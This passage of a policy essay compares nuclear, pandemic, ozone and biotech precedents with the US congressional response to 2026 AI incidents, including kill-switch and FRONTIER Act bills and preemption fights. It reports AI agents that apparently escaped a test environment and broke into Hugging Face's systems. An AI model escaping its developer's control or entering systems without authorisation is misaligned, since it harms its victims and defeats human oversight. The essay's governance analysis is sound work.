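The conventions also required little of countries. Each country decides whether to help and on what terms. The duty to warn covers reactors and a list of other nuclear activities, while warning of any other accident, such as one with a nuclear weapon, is optional. Neither convention sets rules for building or running reactors safely. The convention on warnings needed the consent of only three states to take effect, which it did on 27 October 1986.

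Safety standards took much longer. A text put before the same 1986 session urged states to consider binding standards for nuclear plants and recorded a wish for the agency's own staff to verify compliance (IAEA, 1986). Countries did not agree on the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and under it they review one another's reports instead of admitting inspectors.

Governments could probably agree on a similar duty to warn each other when an AI system has escaped its developer's control and might attack computers abroad. Such a duty might have covered the breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. The incident channel that the United States and China announced that September is a step in this direction. But a government would have a better chance of hiding an AI accident than the Soviet Union had of hiding Chernobyl. Swedish instruments exposed that accident within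 two days, and no instrument at a border can detect an AI system.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. The IAEA had 25 more years of experience than it had at the time of Chernobyl, but this time its members produced only a non-binding action plan, which they endorsed in September 2011.

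Governments had weakened the plan as they negotiated it. Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reports that an earlier draft had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews" of their plants by foreign experts. The new draft only "strongly encouraged" them to host such reviews. The agency had already dropped a target of reviewing 10% of the world's reactors. Canada complained that the plan "will be seen as a timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011).

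Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have forced operators to spend more on protecting their plants. The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia exported the most reactors. According to diplomats in a Bloomberg report carried by Swissinfo, the two governments worked together to stop the amendment even though their relations were at a low point over Ukraine. Opponents argued that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

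In February 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, called it "a success for nuclear safety worldwide" in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved. Both remarks are defensible, since the declaration kept several Swiss principles but no country has to follow them.

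After Fukushima, two rivals agreed easily because both had large nuclear industries and neither wanted to pay for stricter rules. People who discuss an AI treaty usually worry that rivalry will keep the United States and China from agreeing, but the two governments could likewise settle on a declaration that costs their developers nothing.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed millions of people and reached nearly every country. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without the United States. Eighteen months later, it is still not open for signature or in force.

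Negotiators had reached the Pandemic Agreement by putting off its most disputed part, the details of a system for sharing pathogens. Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* explains that the text contains only the system's principles and leaves the details to an annex. A country that finds a dangerous new virus would share samples and the genetic sequence, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries would then hand over data with no guarantee of vaccines in return.

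The resolution set a May 2026 deadline for the annex (The World and Japan Database, 2025). Negotiators missed it. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a finished text. Three more sessions are scheduled between January and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026), and the new deadline is May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement, so it can't take effect until more than seven years after the pandemic began.

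The International Health Regulations, an older set of rules that already required WHO members to report outbreaks, changed faster. Members amended them in 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025, without needing 60 ratifications, for every country except those that had rejected them, such as the United States. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to update technical details. If a capability threshold went out of date, a new one would bind every member that did not object within a fixed period.

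The dispute over the annex could also recur in negotiations on AI. Most countries have no frontier developer, and some would probably ask for access to advanced AI in return for accepting rules on it. If negotiators postponed agreement on access, they might produce a treaty that no country could sign.

### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space compared several of these cases and found that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions are already in place. The table applies these conditions to the three disasters and to a serious AI accident in the near future. The entries for Fukushima and AI are judgements, because The Option Space mentions Fukushima only briefly and discusses AI only in general terms.

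| Condition | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 | AI accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the WHO | No equivalent |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | No, the origin is disputed | Uncertain |
| Harm across borders | Yes, over much of Europe | Little | Yes, almost everywhere | Likely for a cyberattack or a pathogen |
| Political alignment | Yes, on warnings and help | No | Partial | Weak |
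| Available solutions | Yes, published guidelines | Yes, peer reviews and stricter design rules | Partial, with no agreed way to share vaccines | Partial, mainly incident reporting |
| Result | Two binding conventions in 5 months | Non-binding plan in 6 months | Agreement in 5 years, not in force | |

The IAEA was 28 years old at the time of Chernobyl. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. According to The Option Space, the two conventions probably could not have come so quickly through any other body. AI has no such agency. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance can bring governments together, but it has no inspectors and no comparable technical staff.

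Clear attribution may matter less than The Option Space suggests. It describes the dispute over where COVID-19 came from as a notable barrier to cooperation. That dispute did damage relations between the United States and China, but talks on the annex are stalled over who gets vaccines, and proving the origin would not settle that.

Political alignment is the clearest difference between Chernobyl and Fukushima, but observers often infer it from the fact that governments reached an agreement, and then it can't explain the agreement. It would be better to ask beforehand how much an agreement would burden the countries best able to block it. In 1986, a promise to warn the neighbours placed almost no burden on the nuclear powers. The Swiss amendment could have required expensive work on old reactors, and the country with the most reactors opposed it. Three disasters are too few to show which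 of the five conditions are necessary, but they fit this simpler account fairly well.

### The ozone layer

Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol before anyone could identify a person harmed by ozone loss. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, so they expected more skin cancer. They were reasoning from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but the industry held off wider rules for about ten years.

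In March 1985, countries signed a convention that committed them to research and cooperation on protecting the ozone layer, but not to cutting the chemicals that deplete it. Two months later, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened the limits several times. The Option Space puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances since 1990 at 98%.

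Supporters of planned milestones and supporters of rules made after accidents can both cite the Montreal Protocol. Negotiations were under way before the ozone hole became public, but governments agreed to cuts only after the discovery had frightened them. That discovery was a scientific measurement. The equivalent for AI would be a test result so alarming that governments acted on it before an accident. So far, alarming test results have led to little more than precautions by the AI companies themselves.

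All five conditions were present, and the treaty cost little. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, and in 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The Option Space therefore gives DuPont too much credit when it says the company had already developed profitable substitutes. Still, CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company had good reason to expect to profit from whatever replaced them. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected the American benefits, mostly from fewer cancers, to be many times the cost.

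Compliance was also fairly easy to check. A small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and countries report how much they produce and trade. Scientists can check these reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Frontier AI also has few producers. Training a large model takes many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so an inspector could probably find the site, but would need access to the chips to learn what they were doing. The larger difference is financial, because AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither has a substitute to sell. The closest equivalent to DuPont would be a developer that could profit from a ban on frontier models because it had a system almost as useful and much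 easier to control, but no developer has shown that it has one.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and put it into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held back after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger.

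As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these ideas, although nobody had fallen ill. It relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested most of the experiments were safe.

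The pause covered only some experiments, and few laboratories could do them. Nobody was selling a product. A scientist who waited might still publish first, because competitors were waiting too. The NIH paid for much of the American research and could withdraw a grant from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Scientists also had to publish their methods to get credit for a discovery, which made secret violations less rewarding.

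Restraint weakened once scientists and governments had something to gain. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered several bills to extend them but passed none. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar at about the time it was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

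The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 were similar in that they were short and partial and ended with better containment. But AI developers pay for their own research and need not publish it, so no funding agency can discipline them. A government's nearest substitutes are export controls on advanced chips and the conditions in its own contracts. AI is also much further along commercially than genetic engineering was even in 1977, when the race to produce insulin had only begun.

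### Antarctica and outer space

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste on the continent. Seven of the twelve claimed territory there, and the treaty set these claims aside without settling them. The countries gave up little by agreeing not to use Antarctica for war, because it had no permanent population and nobody had found anything there worth the expense of extracting. Cheating was also risky, since each of the original parties can inspect any other country's station at any time.

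In 1988 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty agreed on a convention to regulate mining, but it never took effect. In 1991 they banned mining altogether, before any company had started.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. It was mostly preventive, although an American nuclear test high above the Pacific in 1962 had already damaged several satellites. Bombs in orbit would also have been poor weapons, more expensive than missiles on the ground, less accurate and harder to control. The treaty did not ban the things that the United States and the Soviet Union did value, including spy satellites and long-range missiles that pass through space on their way to a target.

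The Outer Space Treaty provided for much weaker inspection than the Antarctic Treaty. Countries may visit one another's bases on the Moon, but nobody inspects satellites before launch. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a weapon that entered orbit and came down before completing a circuit, and the American government decided that this did not violate the treaty. An agreement with weak inspection can therefore survive between rivals, at least while neither gains much by breaking it.

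The Option Space doubts that governments could repeat these treaties for AI, given competition at home and the growing tendency to treat AI as a national security matter. Restraint would also require governments and companies to give up far more than the Antarctic Treaty did, because they expect frontier AI to bring them wealth and military strength. The talks on autonomous weapons also began before those weapons had done much harm, but armies want them, and after more than a decade the talks have produced no treaty.

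Agreement is easier on uses of AI that neither side wants. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required almost no change from either government, since neither was planning to hand that decision to a machine, though neither can easily check what the other's command system does. The next candidate might be a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, an example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Such a ban would restrict little of what developers do now. If customers start to pay for agents that copy themselves to finish a job faster, the companies that sell them will have a reason to oppose it.

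## What politics did after the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of July 2026 are a fairer test of the accident-driven view than the famous historical cases, because anyone could predict the political response before it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July.

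By early December, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI. Members had introduced several bills, senior Republicans had joined talks on another, and voters had given both chambers to the party that wants more regulation. The incidents contributed to some of these developments, but so did many other factors.

### What existed before July

Washington was already working on frontier AI. Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and national security on 2 June. Two days later Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft law called the Great American AI Act. Its most disputed clause was preemption, which would let the federal law displace state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws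 for 3 years* (2026) both led with this clause. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it. They warned that the technology industry would use it in court to get state laws struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Few people expected a deal. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described one as hard to imagine, since Congress struggles to pass even uncontroversial bills and disagreement among Republicans had already blocked preemption in 2025.

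Some measures that look like responses to the break-in began before Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) dates the launch of Gold Eagle, a federal clearing house for software flaws that AI discovers, to 14 July, and the June order had already required it. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a new body to vet frontier models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Officials had very probably begun considering it before the disclosure a day earlier.

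### Three bills in three days

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role. The bill would set up tests for frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Two House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, followed on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act is a new version of the June draft. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill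 would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". No American state has managed to pass such a provision.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill most closely linked to the break-in. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that ignored the order could pay up to $20 million a day, compared with a maximum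 fine of $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

Yet the bill would probably not have applied to the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points to two clauses. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and a covered system must be one the company offers to others. The July agents started inside a test, and one of the models they ran on was unreleased. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Drafters may have a decent reason for it, since companies that had to report every bad test result would have less incentive to run hard tests. A better exclusion would stop applying once the system left the test environment.

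The FRONTIER Act's emergency power fits the incident better because it covers internal use. But it wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because the commerce secretary can't suspend something nobody has told the department about, and OpenAI discovered its agents' connection to the attack only after it was over.

Few offices can write a bill in two days, so the sponsors had probably been preparing all three before they heard about the incident. The idea of a kill switch also predated the incident, since SB 1047 had contained one in 2024. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which advocates attach old proposals to a new problem.

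Other bills address the incidents more directly. Crowell & Moring list two that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Either could make a developer bear more of the cost of an accident. Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write security standards for organisations that use agents.

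### The September talks

The Senate bill with the best prospects in 2026 never became public. Its authors were Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, who controlled the Senate's timetable. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people involved thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week.

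On 15 September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking such steps. The rule would have been flexible, but weak if the secretary never asked. The senators may not have had escaped agents in mind. Cruz said the proposal would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", although Klobuchar described its purpose more broadly.

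OpenAI wanted a law too. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. One week later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window before the elections was essentially shut.

The House calendar was the obstacle that week. The public was still interested, although Downs's cycle would suggest otherwise. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the House was about to leave for six weeks, until after election day, and that Speaker Mike Johnson did not intend to act on AI first. Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. Trump had gone further on 14 September, calling the idea that AI might take over the world a hoax.

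Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a narrower measure, a kill switch that companies rather than the government would control. He intended to ask for unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. He thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and unlikely in the weeks after them.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that the two parties still disagreed on the text and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

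On the same day, Warner asked for unanimous consent for another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department. He had introduced it with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill, according to Warner's office as reported in Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the objection is weak evidence of how much support it had.

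Trump signed an accord on AI that day with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the accord leaves room for later regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. OpenAI's programme for outside evaluators suggests that the accord has had some effect. But it is not a law and gives no official the power to punish a company that ignores it, and politicians who want to avoid a vote can now cite it as evidence that the government has acted.

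The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September doesn't bind developers to any safety rule either.

### The elections and the new Congress

The 3 November elections changed Congress much more than the September talks had. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator, won a House seat. Lieu will have the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

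Democratic leaders have promised quick action but have not agreed on what to pass. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee on AI, and told the Associated Press that there is "a perception that we haven't done anything" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Cruz thinks such a committee makes no sense because it would take the subject away from his own committee and others. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within 100 days if his colleagues made him majority leader. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory independent evaluations and clear liability for models that companies use only internally, which would have applied quite closely to the July incidents. On 1 December his colleagues re-elected Chuck Schumer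 instead. Schumer's office has promised an "ambitious AI agenda" in January but has set no comparable deadline.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. The July agents had already done that, so the sponsors would need to specify how many of the criteria a system must meet.

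House members have also prepared for another accident. In November, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues write that the caucus is meant to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, find out what happened from contacts in industry and government, and advise Congress. It can't force companies to answer questions, but it might prevent some of the confusion about causes that Elmore fears.

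A president who thinks the danger is a hoax can still veto a bill. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat agrees, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if they end with 259 House seats, 31 Republican representatives. A kill switch might attract that many Republicans, since several have already backed one, but a ban on superintelligence almost certainly would not.

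Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats align their proposals with the priorities in the legislative framework the White House published in March. That might avoid a veto, but those priorities were child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and public education, so a law that followed them closely could leave out dangerous models.

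### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Preemption of state AI laws may decide whether any bill passes, because it is what many technology companies most want from Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump tried again with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes these attempts and the March framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

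A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from asking for more, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced was close to a ceiling. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what California, New York and Illinois have achieved. The bill would leave states free to protect minors, regulate people who deploy and use AI, and set terms for their own purchases, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains.

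On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states set stricter rules than the federal standard, which the earlier version would have barred. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu also says he would reject a federal standard that states could not exceed.

Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law required yearly audits and incident reports within 15 days, while a state required reports within 72 hours but no audits. A court could compare the two laws as a whole, in which case the state might lose its faster deadline, or compare them duty by duty and keep the stricter version of each. Congress could settle this in one sentence, and campaigners should probably care about that sentence as much as the size of the fines.

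Industry argues for one standard on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue, which its economist attributes to faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on the group's own assumptions. At a debate on 1 December, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued more modestly that states could define AI products differently and that smaller businesses would find it hardest to cope (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is more persuasive for consumer products than for frontier models, which only a handful of large companies build.

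Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill failed after the White House opposed it, argued at the same debate that states need to be able to react to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, a significant concession because SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws address those risks.

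Preemption therefore became less favourable to industry between June and November. The break-in may have contributed to this change, but Trahan published her new version two weeks after an election that will put her in the majority, and she needs fewer Republican votes than she did in June.

### Other explanations for the pressure

Congress was much more interested in AI in September than in August. Gold attributes the change to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender likewise dates several new efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public. If public warnings can move Congress, campaigners don't have to wait for an accident.

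The timing isn't conclusive, because Congress was away for much of the time between the incidents and the warnings. The warnings might also have received less attention without the incidents. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal cited the incidents, not the resignation, when they asked for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. But they had introduced the bill in 2025, so the incidents strengthened their case for it.

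Data centres are a larger complication, because no accident made them unpopular. Many voters blame them for rising electricity bills. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to keep the cost of new power infrastructure for data centres off household bills. The bill received 57 votes in the Senate on 30 September, three short of what it needed. Schumer and most Democrats opposed it because it only required state regulators to consider a standard that would do this, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance another bill that deals partly with data centres' energy costs. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state ballot measures to restrict data centres.

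In the autumn after the most famous AI accident so far, legislators made more progress on household electricity costs than on escaped agents, because voters notice a higher bill every month and most lost nothing in the break-in. Fear of losing work to AI also drew attention to economic concerns, and Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to take up workers' welfare alongside safety.

The polls don't separate these causes. In September, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Someone could give that answer because of jobs, electricity, chatbots or fear of extinction. In November, an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring, probably citing the same poll, report that 56% called the subject a "crucial or major factor". The question combined AI with data centres,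 so it didn't distinguish voters angry about a substation from those worried about rogue agents.

Neither result shows that the incidents changed anyone's mind. That would take polls asking the same question before and after July. The incidents may instead have made an existing opinion more important to people, so that a voter who already distrusted AI in June voted on it in November. That would fit Birkland's account, in which a focusing event changes the agenda but doesn't have to change anyone's views. It would still matter, since politicians pay more attention to opinions that decide votes.

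### The July incidents as a warning shot

The MIRI researchers' eight conditions help explain why the response was weak. The scores in this table are judgements based on how the incidents unfolded.

| Condition | Met in July? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | The incidents happened |
| Timely | Probably | Governments can still restrain developers, as far as anyone knows |
| Visceral | Weakly | Nobody died, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing |
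| Sudden | Partly | The attack took days, but details came out over several weeks |
| Unexpected | Partly | OpenAI called it "unprecedented", but specialists had long warned of escapes |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI named its own models |
| Backlash | Partly | Demand for rules grew, but mixed with anger about data centres |
| Available response | Partly | Legislators had bills on audits and reporting, but disagreed about preemption |

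Attribution was easy because the company confessed, whereas it would be very difficult after a pandemic. The incidents were weakest at making a strong impression. In that respect, a break-in at a company most people had never heard of is more like the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid than the petrol queues after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

MIRI's list omits who holds power at the time, a condition that turned out to matter a great deal. If the agents had shut down a hospital network in July, the backlash would have been much greater, but Johnson would still have controlled the House's timetable and Trump would still have had a veto. They might have changed their minds, as politicians often do after deaths. By Kingdon's account, the same break-in would have been more likely to lead to legislation in February 2027, under the new Congress.

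### What became law and what did not

The new federal proposals remained proposals. All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Federal measure | First public | Main effect | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on frontier AI | 2 June | Voluntary standards for new models, clearing house for software flaws | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft 4 June, bill 23 July | Audits, incident reports, emergency power to suspend a model | Trahan is rewriting it |
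| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July | Tests before release, voluntary incident reports | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Ability to shut models down, federal shutdown orders | In a House committee |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | September | AI safety board | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Not passed |
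| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune bill | Never | Protection against catastrophic risks | Not introduced by the end of September |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary audits and internal controls | Signed, not binding |

Congress could still pass an AI law this session, though that would be a surprise. Lieu wants it to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends on 3 January, when all unfinished bills lapse. The House has also passed a defence bill, by 216 votes to 212, that would create a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon. The programme would not cover private developers' own incidents.

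The federal government imposed binding AI rules in 2026 using powers it already had. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable in June. On 16 November it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A scandal over Nvidia's ties to a company suspected of smuggling chips to China had broken less than three weeks earlier, although officials may have been working on the rule already. An agency that already has authority can act while Congress is still arguing, as the nuclear regulator did after Three Mile Island. A general power over dangerous models is therefore more valuable if an agency has it before an accident.

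People who expect rules only after an accident can say that the July incidents were too small, because nobody died and most of the historical laws followed many deaths. This is fair only if they say in advance how large an accident must be to produce rules. They can also cite Solender's observation that Congress now cooperates across parties mostly in a crisis, but his examples are mixed. Congress passed the 2022 gun law a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, but the infrastructure law he also mentions dealt with roads and bridges that had been decaying for decades.

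Planners can say that the leading bill existed six weeks before the incidents, and that its sponsors could use the incidents because they had a bill ready. Nat Purser, who campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she is more hopeful about a federal law than she was a year ago because the public is more engaged and states that have passed their own laws are adding pressure. The pressure from states is an argument for incremental policy. But planners also have to explain why ordinary politics has produced no federal law on frontier models after three years of working groups, drafts and executive orders.

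Five months is too soon to judge the final result. Most of the American safety laws that followed famous accidents passed within eight months, which for the Hugging Face break-in would mean by mid-March 2027. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act that month, a future historian could list it as a quick response to an accident, but it would also come nine months after the June draft and four months after an election in which voters were angry about their electricity bills.

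## Whether either route fits into ten years, and what preparation changes

Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in March 2027, most of its duties would not bind any developer that month. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for auditors. Regulatory lag therefore includes the time needed to detect an incident, draft and pass a law, bring it into force, and hire people to enforce it.

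### The five parts of regulatory lag

Detecting an AI incident can take months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a database of press reports to study 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and early 2025. The average delay between an incident and a report was 170 days. That figure may include follow-up articles about crashes that the local press covered the same day, so it probably overstates how long people took to notice. But a runaway AI agent can go unnoticed for longer than a crash on a public road because it leaves no visible damage. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

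The main bills already existed when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, so drafting caused no delay. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before the disclosure. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act already included incident reporting and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

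Passing legislation is slower. The June draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its drafters split it up to avoid so many referrals. Eleven bills cleared committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

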